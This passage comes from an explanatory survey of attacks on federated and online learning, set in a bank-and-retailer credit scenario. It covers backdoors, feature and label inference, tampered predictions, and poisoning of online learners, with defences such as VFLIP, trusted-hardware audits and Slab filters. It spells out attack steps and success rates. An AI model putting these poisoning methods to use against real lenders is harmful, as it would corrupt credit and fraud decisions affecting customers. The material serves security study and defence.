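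Results on harder images are another reason for caution. Lian and colleagues controlled 4 of 100 clients, so most rounds contained no attacker. On two simple image datasets, Multi-Krum and two other filters kept the backdoor's success rate below 3%. On a harder dataset, the full trigger still worked 9% to 28% of the time, and 71% of the time when the server only clipped updates and added a little noise.

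One of those filters, FLTrust, compares each update with one that the server computes from its own small, clean dataset. This could suit a federation of banks that can agree on a set of reference payments. The set would have to include unusual customers and rare types of fraud, or the server would again discount updates from banks whose data contains them.

All the rules that filter or reweight individual updates conflict with secure aggregation, which hides those updates from the server. If banks use secure aggregation to keep the server from reconstructing their customers' records, the server also can't find the bank that sent $-10$.

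## Attacks between organisations that hold different columns about the same people

In vertical federated learning, organisations hold different columns about the same people, unlike the federations discussed so far, whose members keep similar tables about different people. Suppose the active party is a bank that knows its borrowers' ages, incomes and repayment records, and the passive party is a retailer that knows what many of those borrowers spend. A model that uses both sets of columns may predict defaults better than the bank could alone.

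The retailer takes part in every prediction as well as in training, so each organisation has chances to attack that members of a horizontal federation don't have.

### Matching records, training and predicting

The two organisations must first find the customers they share. *On the Inference (In-)Security of Vertical Federated Learning* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure. The organisations agree on an identifier, such as an account number, and a standard format for it. They then run private set intersection, a cryptographic protocol that reveals which identifiers appear in both tables without revealing the rest. Training then repeats the following steps.

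1. The bank picks a batch of shared customers and sends the retailer their identifiers.
2. Each organisation runs its own columns through its own part of the model, the bottom model. This turns each customer's features into a short list of numbers, the output.
3. The bank feeds both outputs into the top model, which predicts whether each customer will repay, and compares the predictions with the labels.
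4. The bank computes how the error would change with each number in the retailer's output, and sends the retailer this gradient.
5. Both organisations use the gradients to adjust their parts of the model.

To score a new applicant, they go through the first three steps without the labels. The bank typically pays the retailer for each request.

| | Bank | Retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Sees in training | Its own columns, the labels, the retailer's outputs | Its own columns, the gradients for its outputs |
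| Controls in training | The labels, the top model, its own bottom model | Its own columns and bottom model |
| Sees at prediction | The score and the retailer's output | Which customer the bank is asking about |
| Controls at prediction | Its own columns, whom to ask about | The output it sends |

Even when both organisations use this system honestly, the retailer learns which of its customers deal with the bank and, from each request, who is applying for credit. The bank never sees the retailer's raw values, so it can't check whether they satisfy any feasibility constraints.

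### Solving for a hidden feature

*Feature Inference Attack on Model Predictions in Vertical Federated Learning* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2020) examines how much a bank can learn about a partner's columns from a finished model and its predictions. It assumes that cryptography hides all intermediate outputs and gradients. The bank sees the final probabilities and the model's parameters, including the weights on its partner's features, because it needs the parameters to explain its decisions. The bank is honest-but-curious and does all its analysis privately.

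Logistic regression multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results to a constant called the intercept, and converts the total $s$ into a probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-s})$. Anyone who knows the probability can reverse the last step:

$$s = \ln \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

This quantity is the log-odds. Suppose the joint model gives an applicant a default probability of 0.8, so the log-odds are $\ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.386$. The bank works out that its own features and the intercept contribute 0.7, so the retailer's part must be 0.686. If the retailer has a single feature, with a weight of 0.49, the bank can recover its exact value, $0.686/0.49 = 1.4$, from this one prediction.

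Now let the retailer add a second feature with a weight of 0.2. The bank knows only that

$$0.49\,a + 0.2\,b = 0.686,$$

which is true of $a = 1.4$ and $b = 0$, of $a = 1$ and $b = 0.98$, and of infinitely many other pairs. Scoring the applicant again with different values in the bank's own columns doesn't help, because the retailer's part of the total stays the same. Retraining the model might, since new weights would give the bank a second equation about the same two numbers. Luo and colleagues did not test this, but it follows from the algebra.

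A model with more than two classes reveals more. It computes a total $z_k$ for each class $k$ and converts the totals into probabilities $v_k$ with the softmax. The totals themselves are not recoverable, but their differences are:

$$\ln v_k - \ln v_{k+1} = z_k - z_{k+1}.$$

With $c$ classes, the bank gets $c-1$ equations. It can subtract the contribution of its own features from each, leaving $\Theta x = a$, where $x$ holds the $d$ hidden features and $\Theta$ holds the differences between their weights in neighbouring classes. Luo and colleagues give the condition for exact recovery as $d \le c-1$, but the columns of $\Theta$ must also be linearly independent. If the weight differences for one hidden feature were always double those for another, the bank could recover only a weighted sum of the two.

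In the paper's example, a bank with a three-class model solves two equations for a customer's deposit and number of online purchases. It gets 8,011.8 and 3.046 instead of the true values, 8,000 and 3, because of rounding in the calculation.

As the algebra predicts, the attack recovered up to 10 hidden features without error on a drive-diagnosis table with 11 classes. Most credit models have only two classes, so a retailer that contributes several columns is safe from exact recovery from a single prediction. The bank can still guess the values by choosing the smallest ones that fit the equations. For the two features above, those are $a = 1.20$ and $b = 0.49$. This works well if the true values tend to be small. With all features scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the calculated upper bound on the average squared error was 0.14 for a table of credit-card customers and 0.60 for a table from a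 bank's marketing campaign.

### Trees, forests and neural networks

A decision tree gives the bank a class rather than a probability, but the bank can use the tree's questions to narrow down the hidden values. Luo and colleagues describe a tree with five routes from the first question to a leaf. The bank knows that the customer is 25 and earns 2,000, which rules out three of the routes. Only one of the other two ends in the predicted class, and it requires a deposit above 5,000, so the bank learns that the customer's deposit is above that amount. If several routes remain, the bank picks one at random.

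Neural networks and random forests are too complicated to work through backwards like this. Instead, the bank collects predictions over weeks or months and trains a generator that turns the bank's own columns and random numbers into guesses at the hidden features. The bank feeds each guess into the joint model along with its own columns, compares the prediction with the real one, and adjusts the generator to reduce the difference. A random forest doesn't have the gradients this requires, so the bank first trains a neural network to imitate the forest.

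The table below gives the average squared error on the marketing data when the joint model was a logistic regression and the partner held 40% of the features.

| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| Full generator | 0.122 |
| Without the random numbers | 0.151 |
| Without the bank's own columns | 0.171 |
| Random guessing | 0.246 |
| Fitting the hidden values directly, without a generator | 0.286 |

The generator's error is about half that of random guessing, but this comparison exaggerates its advantage because the spread of random guesses adds to their error. Always guessing 0.5 would have given an error between about 0.16 and 0.18, depending on which of the paper's two random guessers the table refers to. The generator's error is a quarter to a third lower than that.

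The attack works best on features correlated with the bank's own. For instance, the bank could infer a retailer's estimate of a customer's wealth from income more easily than it could infer the number of purchases. The attack was more accurate against neural networks than against the simpler models. Against random forests, when the partner held a tenth of the features, it placed hidden values on the correct side of more than 80% of the trees' splits on two of the tables.

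### What the retailer can do about predictions

The easiest defence is to give the bank less precise predictions. If the system rounds probabilities down to one decimal place, a reported 0.8 could be anything up to 0.9, and the retailer's single feature could be anything from 1.4 to 3.06. With three decimal places, the range is only 1.40 to 1.41. On real tables, Luo and colleagues found that rounding to one decimal place made equation solving worse than random guessing, while rounding to three made little difference. Rounding hardly affected the generator, because it learns from the overall pattern across many predictions.

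Differential privacy would make the model useless here, because the prediction would have to stay about the same whatever the applicant's record contained. Encrypting the intermediate outputs doesn't help, because the attack never uses them. Encrypting the model's parameters would help, but then the bank couldn't check the model or explain why it rejected someone.

Luo and colleagues also suggest that the parties count classes and hidden features before they start, and drop features that are highly correlated with the bank's. Counting is easy and would stop a retailer from contributing only one column to a two-class model. Dropping features may reduce accuracy, but the researchers did not measure by how much.

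These attacks need the retailer's weights. If the retailer keeps its bottom model private, an attacker would have to work from the model's outputs, which also leak information about the inputs. Huang and colleagues tested four methods of reconstructing the inputs from intermediate outputs, with a third-party coordinator as the attacker. On two tables, all four scored above the level the researchers considered safe. Adding a training penalty for information about the raw features in the outputs brought every score below that level and reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point.

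### Reading labels from gradients

The retailer may want to know which of its customers defaulted. It has no labels, but in the simplest systems it can infer them from the gradients.

Take a top model that has no parameters of its own and just adds up the parties' outputs before applying the softmax. For each customer, the gradient is the predicted probabilities minus the true label. Suppose the model gives a loan a 70% chance of repayment, 20% of late payment and 10% of a charge-off, and the borrower in fact paid late. The gradient is

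$$(0.7,\ 0.2,\ 0.1) - (0,\ 1,\ 0) = (0.7,\ -0.8,\ 0.1).$$

Only the entry for the true class is negative, so the retailer can read off the label. *LEA* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that this is up to 100% accurate.

A top model with its own parameters rescales and mixes these numbers, so their signs no longer reveal the label directly. With two classes, the length of the gradient can still reveal it. If the model gives a loan a 20% chance of default, the error is $-0.8$ for a borrower who defaulted and $0.2$ for one who repaid. Since most borrowers repay, the model usually predicts a low chance of default, so defaulters tend to have longer gradients.

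Some systems send the retailer only an average over a batch, but this isn't always enough. In a joint logistic regression, the gradient for the retailer's weights is the sum of each customer's features multiplied by that customer's error, apart from a known factor for the batch size. The retailer knows the features. Suppose two customers have features $(1, 2)$ and $(3, 1)$, and the summed gradient is $(-0.2, -1.4)$. Then

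$$e_1 + 3e_2 = -0.2, \qquad 2e_1 + e_2 = -1.4,$$

which gives $e_1 = -0.8$ and $e_2 = 0.2$, so the first customer defaulted. *VTarbel* (2025) cites earlier work that recovered every label by solving such a system. For a single batch, this requires at least as many features as customers, so larger batches protect a retailer's partner if the retailer has few columns.

Encrypting the gradients blocks all of these methods, as long as the retailer can update its model without decrypting them. Adding noise is a weaker defence because the same customer appears in each pass over the data. The retailer can average that customer's noisy gradients and may recover the sign or length.

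### Guessing labels from a trained local model

The retailer can also infer labels from its own bottom model. Training adjusts this model to help predict repayment, so customers with the same label may end up with similar outputs. In a model completion attack, the retailer obtains a few labelled records, attaches a small classifier to its bottom model, and trains the classifier on those records. It then uses the combined model to predict everyone else's labels. In a more aggressive version, the retailer raises its own learning rate during joint training, which makes the top model rely more on the retailer's outputs.

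Liu, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Trigger Essential?*, used a similar method on Criteo, a table of online advertisements whose labels record whether the user clicked. The attacker was one of three passive parties and had one labelled record for each of the two classes. It grouped its outputs into clusters, matched the clusters to the labelled records, and got 65.5% of labels right. This is better than guessing at random, but always guessing "no click" would have been more accurate if users clicked on fewer than about a third of the advertisements.

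Jiang and colleagues removed the need for labelled records. Their attacker divides its customers into as many clusters as there are labels, then tries every way of assigning labels to clusters. For each assignment, it trains a simulated model for one round and compares the gradient with the one from the real first round. It then chooses the assignment whose gradient is closest. Two labels give only two possible assignments, but ten give more than three million, so the researchers also devised a version that compares labels in pairs.

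Jiang and colleagues report that common defences, such as adding noise to gradients or compressing them, did little to stop the attack. But the attack depends on the clusters matching the labels, which they call their most critical assumption. They support this assumption with studies of images, where pictures of the same digit look alike. A retailer's customers would more naturally fall into high and low spenders, or families and single people, than into those who repay a loan and those who don't. When the top model has its own parameters, they also assume that the initial parameters of the real and simulated top models have the same sign, but ordinary networks start with a mixture of signs.

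Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Label Inference Attacks in Vertical Federated Learning*, give a more general reason for doubt. They measured how much information each layer of the joint model carried about the labels. The peak in the top model was at least 13 times the peak in the bottom models. The bottom models mostly summarised features, and the top model linked them to labels. When the researchers replaced the original labels with new ones that didn't follow the natural groupings of the images, attacks based on local models became much less accurate or failed.

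All of these experiments used images, but the finding probably matters more for tables, where labels such as default often don't match any obvious grouping. It also suggests a defence, which is to move layers from the bottom models to the top model so that the passive parties hold less that relates to the labels. Moving one layer helped substantially, and moving three reduced the attacks to guessing. This defence doesn't stop a retailer from reading labels directly from gradients. A shallower bottom model may also make it easier for the bank to reconstruct the retailer's features, because the model's output is closer to the raw data.

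### Planting a backdoor without labels

Unlike a malicious client in a horizontal federation, the retailer can't change any labels, because the bank holds them. To make the model associate a trigger with "will repay", it has to put the trigger into records of people who did repay, but it doesn't know who repaid. It can also change only its own columns, and the bank's columns still support the correct prediction.

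*BadVFL* (Naseri, Han and De Cristofaro, 2023) solved this in two stages. The attacker first trains honestly and uses model completion to estimate the labels. It then picks a source class, such as people who will default, and a target class, such as people who will repay. It adds the trigger to copies of some source records and runs them through its bottom model, then alters some target records so that their outputs resemble those of the triggered copies. The bank attaches its correct "repaid" labels to the altered records, so the top model learns to associate such outputs with repayment. At prediction time, the attacker adds the trigger to a source record to make the top model predict repayment.

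The attacker has to decide when to switch from one stage to the other. On Criteo, the only tabular dataset in the study, the attacker held half of the columns, had 100 labelled records, and altered 10% of the target records. The table below shows the results of switching at different points in a run of 100 rounds. Without an attack, the model was 71% accurate.

| Round of the switch | Attack success rate | Accuracy on clean records |
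|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20% | 71% |
| 40 | 45% | 70% |
| 70 | 79% | 67% |
| 90 | 51% | 71% |

An attacker that switches early from estimating labels to planting the backdoor has to work with poor estimates, but waiting too long leaves too little time to plant it. Naseri and colleagues found that the attacker needed to estimate about 60% of labels correctly.

The best result is less impressive than it looks. Criteo has two classes and the clean model was wrong 29% of the time, so some source records would have received the target label without a trigger. The study doesn't report how many. The trigger set half of the attacker's numerical features to a value outside their normal range. A bank would reject such values in an application form, but in this setting it never sees them.

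Naseri and colleagues tested defences only on images. When the server added noise to the participants' outputs, the attack's success rate fell from 85% to between 42% and 58%, with almost no loss of accuracy. Discarding the most unusual outputs in each class reduced the rate to 34%, but the researchers told the server how many records were poisoned, which a real bank wouldn't know.

### Doing without the trigger

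A client in a horizontal federation needs a trigger because other organisations use the trained model without the client's involvement. The retailer, however, takes part in every prediction. Liu, Lou and colleagues point out that it can therefore skip the poisoning and send a false output when it wants a different answer.

Their attacker trains honestly and keeps a copy of its outputs. After training, it estimates the labels with the clustering method described above and finds the centre of the outputs for the target label. To get a borrower accepted, it sends this centre instead of the borrower's real output. If there are several passive parties, it multiplies the centre by slightly more than the number of honest parties per attacker, so that the honest outputs don't outweigh it. It also adds a little random noise, since the bank might notice repeated identical outputs.

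On four image datasets with four passive parties, the new attack succeeded 85% to 94% of the time when the attacker aimed to change the answer for any record. Three older attacks that use triggers never exceeded 12%. But on Criteo, the only tabular dataset in the study, the new attack reached 100% and the older ones reached 99.9%, so the new attack had no real advantage there.

The Criteo figures may not even show that the attacks worked, because the models may have given the target label to most records anyway. In the runs with the older attacks, the models correctly labelled at least 99.7% of training records with the target label but only about 77.5% of test records overall, so they must often have given the target label to other records too. They would have done so for about 45% of the other records if the two labels were equally common, and for about 89% if three-quarters of all records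 had the target label.

The idea is still sound, and defences that look for poisoned training data don't help against it, because the attack doesn't poison any. The researchers proposed a defence in which the bank records the maximum length of each party's outputs during training and rejects anything longer at prediction time. This cut the attack's success rate to below 7% on the two simpler image datasets, but the rate stayed at 36% and 63% on the two harder ones. They did not test the defence on Criteo. It would also miss an attacker with enough influence to succeed without exaggerating its output, and a retailer that is the bank's only partner may have that much.

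### Purifying suspicious outputs

*VFLIP* (Cho, Han and colleagues, 2024) instead checks whether the parties' outputs are consistent with each other. A customer's spending, income and phone use are related, so each party's output partly indicates what the others should be. The server trains a network on outputs from the end of training to predict one party's output from another's. At prediction time, the network uses each party's output to predict every other party's. An output receives one vote against it for each prediction it is too far from. The server discards any output with more votes than half the number of participants, and the network reconstructs the full set from the rest.

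The researchers tested this on marketing data from a bank. One attack was VILLAIN, which adds its trigger to the attacker's outputs instead of the attacker's raw data. The other has the same name as the BadVFL attack by Naseri and colleagues but is a different attack.

| Attackers | Attack | Success, no defence | Success, with VFLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of four parties, has to infer labels | BadVFL | 26.9% | 10.5% |
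| One of four parties, has to infer labels | VILLAIN | 46.0% | 5.6% |
| One of four parties, knows labels | BadVFL | 92.1% | 12.5% |
| One of four parties, knows labels | VILLAIN | 100.0% | 9.4% |
| Three of eight parties, know labels | BadVFL | 100.0% | 17.7% |
| Three of eight parties, know labels | VILLAIN | 100.0% | 17.1% |

This is the best evidence on tabular data that a defence can stop backdoors in vertical federated learning. The defence lowered accuracy by between 2 and 3.5 percentage points. The results also suggest how much not having labels weakens an attack, although the comparison isn't clean because the attackers who knew the labels also poisoned more records and started earlier.

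Cho and colleagues assume that attackers make up less than half of the participants. A bank working with one retailer doesn't meet this condition if either is an attacker. With two participants, an output can receive at most one vote, and the server needs more than one to discard it, so it would never discard anything. Passing the outputs through the network might still weaken a small trigger.

### Tampering with predictions

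A retailer could also try to make the bank's predictions generally worse, perhaps to help a rival lender. In VeFIT, an attack developed by Huang and colleagues, the retailer behaves honestly until the model is in use. It first trains a substitute for the top model, using labels it inferred during training. In the experiments, it had 10% of the training labels. It then looks for a fixed change to its data, and an altered version of its bottom model, that together make the substitute give wrong answers while keeping the outputs close to the honest ones. It can then apply both to any customer without further calculation.

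| Data | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, every prediction attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing | 75.0% | 54.2% |
| Card fraud | 98.0% | 48.6% |

The attack brought both models close to random guessing, so the bank would probably have done better using only its own columns. A bank would notice this once it found out which payments were fraudulent, but that takes time. With loans, it could take many months to learn the outcomes.

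Three existing detectors, including VFLIP, did little better than chance on these two tables and two image datasets. They caught 29% of the tampered predictions on average, and about half of their alarms were false. The detectors flag outputs with unusual statistics, and VeFIT is designed to keep its outputs close to normal.

### Auditing the retailer's calculations

Since the false outputs look normal, Huang and colleagues proposed checking the calculation instead. Their system, VeFIA, uses a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor whose contents the machine's owner can't read or alter. The bank can verify remotely that the sealed part of the retailer's machine is running the right program.

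Before the parties match their records, the sealed part computes a hash of the retailer's data, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data. It also hashes the retailer's bottom model once the bank is satisfied with the model's accuracy. During operation, the bank secretly sends the sealed part a random sample of the customers it is scoring. The sealed part checks both hashes and recalculates the outputs for those customers, with help from the coordinator for the later layers. If any result differs from what the retailer sent, the bank knows the retailer cheated.

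If the retailer tampers with $T$ of $N$ predictions and the bank audits $n$ of them, the chance of catching at least one is

$$1 - \binom{N-T}{n} \bigg/ \binom{N}{n} \;\approx\; 1 - \left(1 - \frac{n}{N}\right)^{T}.$$

On the marketing data, the system could audit 34.4% of 21,969 predictions without slowing the service. If the retailer tampered with about 22 of the predictions, or 0.1%, the audit would catch it with 99.99% probability. On the fraud data, the audit would reach the same probability if about 19 of 170,589 predictions, or 0.01%, were tampered with. The paper's headline threshold of 5.4% is an average that includes two image datasets, whose larger models take much longer to audit. The audit raised no false alarms, and it should also catch the triggerless attack, although the researchers did not test this.

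The audit works less well against a retailer that wants to help one accomplice. On the marketing data, a single false output would go undetected about two times in three. The bank also has to trust that the coordinator won't collude with the retailer, and that nobody breaks into the sealed processor indirectly, for example by measuring its power use.

Finally, a hash can show that the data hasn't changed since it was hashed, but not that it was true to begin with. Huang and colleagues argue that false data would make the trained model less accurate, and the bank would refuse to use the model. Their argument is convincing for large-scale falsification, but changing one accomplice's row before the data is hashed would hardly affect accuracy, and the row would then pass every audit.

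## Poisoning a model that updates after every record

To attack a federation, someone has to belong to it or break into a member's systems. A lender whose model learns online is easier to reach, because an attacker can add a record to the training data just by taking out a loan.

### The same four records in two orders

The standard method for such models is online gradient descent. When a record with features $x_t$ and label $y_t$ arrives, the learner takes one step against the gradient of its error on that record:

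$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta_t\, g_t .$$

Here $g_t$ is the gradient, $w_t$ the model's weights and $\eta_t$ the step size, which may shrink over time. Many learners also pull the weights slightly towards zero at each step, which is called regularisation. The learner doesn't go back to earlier records.

Suppose a lender's model has one feature, an applicant's income relative to the average, and the label is $+1$ for a repaid loan and $-1$ for a charge-off. The model predicts repayment when $wx$ is positive. With logistic loss, $\ell = \ln(1+e^{-ywx})$, the update becomes

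$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \eta\,\frac{y\,x}{1+e^{\,y w_t x}}.$$

The weight starts at 1 and the step size is 0.5. An attacker inserts two records into the stream, both for high earners who defaulted (feature 2, label $-1$). The first lowers the weight to $1 - 1/(1+e^{-2}) = 0.119$. Two clean records also arrive, both for above-average earners who repaid (feature 1, label $+1$).

| Order of arrival | Start | After 1st | After 2nd | After 3rd | After 4th |
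|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poison, poison, clean, clean | 1 | 0.119 | −0.440 | −0.136 | 0.131 |
| Clean, clean, poison, poison | 1 | 1.134 | 1.256 | 0.331 | −0.329 |

A learner that fitted all four records together would get the same model whatever their order. When the model updates after each record, even the sign of the final weight depends on the order. If the poison comes first, the clean records repair the model, but it gets both of those people wrong because the weight is still negative when each record arrives. If the poison comes last, the model gets both people right but ends up favouring low earners over high earners.

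The damage also depends on the step size. If the four steps shrink from 0.5 to 0.25, 0.167 and 0.125, the final weight is −0.006 when the poison comes first and 0.676 when it comes last. Early records now have the most influence, so early poison does more damage even to the final model.

### An attacker who knows the whole stream

Wang and Chaudhuri (2018), in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*, made the first systematic study of this problem and named two goals. A semi-online attacker wants to harm the final model, which suits a lender that trains in one pass and then stops updating. A fully online attacker wants to harm predictions throughout. If $f(w)$ is the error rate of a model with weights $w$, and $T$ is the number of records, the two attackers maximise

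$$f(w_T) \quad \text{and} \quad \sum_{t=1}^{T} f(w_t).$$

The attacker knows the learner's method, settings and defences, and every record in the stream, including those still to come. It can replace up to $K$ records with any values in the permitted range. In a stream of 400 records, there are about $10^{55}$ ways to choose 40 to replace, so the attacker can't try them all. The attack simplifies the search in three ways.

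The error rate is hard to optimise because it jumps whenever a prediction flips. The attacker instead takes a separate set of labelled records, reverses their labels, and looks for edits that make the model fit the reversed labels.

Second, it works out how much each record affects later models. A change to one record alters the next weight, which alters the one after it, and so on. The chain rule multiplies these effects together. In the loan example, a small change in the weight just before the two clean records shrinks by about 12% with each record, so about 77% of it is left at the end.

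Third, the attacker narrows down the positions. Wang and Chaudhuri tried three strategies:

- The incremental attack repeatedly edits whichever record currently has the largest effect.
- The interval attack tries blocks of $K$ consecutive records and keeps the most damaging block.
- The teach-and-reinforce attack edits records at the start of the stream, then spreads the remaining edits evenly over the rest.

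The tests of these attacks used streams of 400 records from a synthetic dataset, two image datasets and Spambase, a table that describes emails by features such as word frequencies. The incremental and interval attacks generally did the most harm to the final model, and teach-and-reinforce did the most harm to predictions throughout the stream. The table below shows where the incremental and interval attacks concentrated their edits on Spambase.

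| Step size | To harm the final model | To harm predictions throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | End of stream | Start |
| Shrinks slowly, as $1/\sqrt{t}$ | End of stream | Start |
| Shrinks fast, as $1/t$ | Start | Start |

The loan example shows the same pattern. Learners with fast-shrinking steps were also the most vulnerable, probably because their models depend heavily on a few early records.

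On every dataset except the synthetic one, the new attacks did more damage than one that ignored the order of the records. That attack used a method designed for ordinary training and inserted its records at random positions. Because both the records and their timing differed from those of the new attacks, the comparison doesn't show how much of the advantage came from timing. A simpler attack that flipped the labels of the first, the last or random records also did less damage, even when the researchers counted only its best result, so good timing alone isn't enough to match the new attacks.

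The attacks only had to keep each scaled feature between −1 and 1, so the poisoned records could be infeasible. For example, a poisoned email could contain every listed word at its maximum frequency. The attacker edited only features, because changing $x$ to $-x$ has the same effect on the update as flipping the label. This works when the range is symmetric, but many real columns have no meaningful opposite value.

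Wang and Chaudhuri suggested using an average of recent weights as a defence but did not test it. In the loan example, averaging the last three weights gives 0.42 when the poison comes last, which would keep the model's predictions correct. When the poison comes first, the average is −0.148, although the latest weight has recovered to 0.131. Averaging therefore seems to work better against late poison than early poison.

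### Planning without knowing the future

Real attackers don't know which records will arrive next, and *Online Data Poisoning Attacks* (Zhang, Zhu and Lessard, 2019) drops the assumption that they do. Its attacker sees each record just before the learner does and can alter it, but otherwise knows only the past records, the learner's starting weights and its update rule. A later paper, *Attacks on Online Learners*, points out that an attacker who knows the future records is in effect solving an offline problem.

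They treat the attack as a control problem, like steering a vehicle in changing wind. It has three parts:

- The state is the model's current weights $w_t$ and the incoming record $z_t$.
- The action is the record $a_t$ that the attacker passes on to the learner.
- The cost combines how far the model is from what the attacker wants and how much the attacker had to change the record.

The attacker tries to keep the total cost low:

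$$\sum_t \gamma^t \big[\lambda\, g_{\text{model}}(w_t) + g_{\text{edit}}(z_t, a_t)\big].$$

The number $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two costs, and $\gamma$, slightly below 1, makes later costs count less.

In the loan example, suppose that the two clean records are about to arrive and that the attacker can set the feature to anything between −2 and 2. The attacker wants to minimize a total penalty, which is the square of each change plus 50 for every update that leaves the weight positive. Changing the first record's feature from 1 to −2 adds 9 and moves the weight to 0.119, which is still positive. A greedy attacker, who considers only the current step, compares a penalty of 59 with the edit to 50 without it and leaves the record alone. This attacker leaves the second record alone for the same reason, for a total penalty of 100. An attacker who looks two steps ahead finds that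 editing both records makes the weight negative, for a total penalty of $9 + 50 + 9 = 68$.

One of the two attacks by Zhang and colleagues plans ahead in this way. For each incoming record, the attacker does the following.

1. It draws a plausible sequence of future records from those it has already seen.
2. It finds the best edits for the next $h$ records in that sequence.
3. It makes only the first edit, then plans again when the next real record arrives.

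The other attack trains a neural network in advance to choose the edits. The network uses little computation once the stream is running, and in principle the attack works even if the attacker doesn't know the update rule.

In a simulation, the learner had to estimate the centres of two clusters of numbers, and the attacker tried to push the estimates away from those centres. The costs over 500 records were as follows.

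| Attacker | Total cost |
|---|---|
| No attack | 3,643 |
| Greedy | 3,372 |
| Trained network | 1,267 |
| Planner, looking 100 records ahead | 1,265 |
| Attacker who knows all future records | 1,256 |

The planner's cost was within 1% of the cost with full knowledge. Ten further tests used real data, eight of them on tables such as banknote measurements and medical records. The planner matched the fully informed attacker in all seven tests where it looked 80 records ahead. In the other three, it could look only 20 ahead, and the trained network outperformed it. The greedy attacker achieved little in any test.

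These results show that an attacker doesn't need to know future records if they resemble past ones. But the test conditions favored the attacker, because the attacker had 1,000 earlier records and the researchers built each stream by repeatedly drawing rows from a fixed table. One table, Sonar, has only 208 rows, so the attacker had probably seen nearly all of them. In a real stream with concept drift, old records would be a worse guide to new ones.

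Zhang and colleagues also proved an upper bound on how much the attacker loses by estimating the distribution of records instead of knowing it, but the bound is loose. With their $\gamma$ of 0.99, it is useful only if the error in the estimate is less than about 0.01, on a scale where the maximum is 2.

Computing time is another obstacle. The planner had up to 24 hours for 300 records, or nearly five minutes each. That is too slow for a stream of card payments but fast enough for a small lender's loan book.

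### Filters that discard suspicious records

*An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2019) examines when simple filters stop these attacks. The attacker adds records, rather than editing existing ones, to move the model to a particular target. The learner discards any record outside a permitted region, which the attacker knows. The paper analyses four defences, which are easiest to compare on the loan example. Suppose the average feature value is 1 for borrowers who repay and −1 for those who default.

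A norm limit discards records whose features are too large overall. To keep ordinary records, the lender must allow a feature value of 1. The attacker can then send records of high earners (feature 1) with the label $-1$, each of which lowers the weight. Wang and colleagues proved that a norm limit always allows rapid poisoning. The number of poisoned records needed grows only with the logarithm of the required precision, so each tenfold reduction in the distance to the target takes the same number of extra records.

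With a labelling oracle, the attacker supplies only the features, and the oracle labels the record. If everyone with an above-average income repays and everyone else defaults, $yx$ is positive for every correctly labelled record, so no record can lower the weight. With more features or messier labels, some correctly labelled records may push the model towards the target.

A distance-to-centroid filter discards records that are too far from the average for their label. To lower the weight, a record labelled $-1$ needs a positive feature, which puts it more than 1 away from that label's average of $-1$. With a limit of 0.9, no such record gets through. With a limit of 1.2, a record with a feature of 0.2 gets through, but it lowers the weight from its starting value by about 0.055, compared with 0.881 for the original poison.

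The Slab defence measures distance only along the line between the two averages, $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$, and keeps a record if

$$\big|(\mu_+ - \mu_-)\cdot(x - \mu_y)\big| \le \tau .$$

With a single feature, Slab works just like the distance filter. With many features, the distance filter adds up differences in every column, including those unrelated to repayment, so its limit has to be loose to keep most clean records. Slab measures differences only in the direction that separates the two labels, so its limit can be strict.

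| Defence | Rapid poisoning is possible if | The target is out of reach if |
|---|---|---|
| Norm limit | Always | Never |
| Labelling oracle | Correctly labelled records of any small size can point from the current model to the target | The permitted records all lie in a convex region with none pointing to the target |
| Distance to centroid | The limit is larger than the distance from either average to zero | The limit is small enough and both averages point away from the target |
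| Slab | The permitted band for either label includes zero | Neither band includes zero and the target runs against the difference between the averages |

"Zero" here means a record whose scaled features are all zero. If the filter permits records around this point, the attacker can find records with small feature values that push the model in any direction.

In experiments on a breast cancer table, film reviews and two image datasets, Slab could block the attacks while keeping 70% to 80% of clean records. The measured boundaries between success and failure didn't always match the theory, because a strict filter can slow an attack so much that the attacker runs out of records.

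The guarantees only rule out the attacker reaching one particular target model, so the attacker might still do some damage while moving the model towards it. The guarantees also depend on the learner calculating the averages from clean data that the attacker can't tamper with. If incomes rise over the years, the lender will need to update the averages, and an attacker's records could then influence the filter.

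### Easy and hard learning problems

A fully online attacker also has to shift the model faster than the clean records correct it. Wang and colleagues use two invented cases to show how much the attacker's success depends on the problem. In both, the learner uses a norm limit, the weakest defence, and the attacker adds one record for every ten clean ones.

In the easy case, the only feature is 1 or −1 and the label is its sign, so any clean record gives the model all the information it needs. The attacker can't cause errors on more than 10% of clean records, however it times the attack.

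The hard case has 10,000 columns, and each clean record has a non-zero value in only one of them, so it corrects only one weight. A poisoned record can shift all 10,000 weights slightly. For any given column, about 1,000 poisoned records arrive between one clean record that uses it and the next. With probability above 99%, the attacker can cause errors on at least half of the first million clean records.

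The experiments showed the same contrast. With 10% of the stream poisoned at random positions, the error rate was lowest on the breast cancer data, which has nine features, and highest on the film reviews, which have 100. On the reviews, each poisoned record could cause more than one error when the defence was weak. Slab worked best overall. The error rate was usually lowest when the filter kept 70% or 90% of clean records, because stricter filters discarded too much useful data.

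A loan table with a dozen numerical columns is probably closer to the easy case. A payments table with a separate column for each of 10,000 shops could be closer to the hard case, because each payment contains information about only one shop.

### Preparing the model for one bad update

A lender that monitors accuracy may notice a gradual decline and stop training. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data*, designed an attack to avoid this. It first changes the model over many updates while keeping accuracy close to normal. A final batch of records, the trigger batch, then causes a sudden drop. (A backdoor trigger, by contrast, works on a record at prediction time.)

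Training on a batch $S$ with step size $\eta$ changes the error on other data by approximately

$$-\eta\, \nabla L_{\text{other}} \cdot \nabla L_S .$$

Normally the gradients for one batch and for the rest of the data point in similar directions, so a step that reduces the error on the batch also reduces it on the rest. During the preparation phase, the attacker alters records so that the two gradients point in opposite directions for the trigger batch. Learning from that batch then makes the model worse on the rest of the data, even if the batch is clean.

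The data were images of handwritten digits and everyday objects. The table gives the accuracy on the object images before and after the last batch.

| Setting | Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
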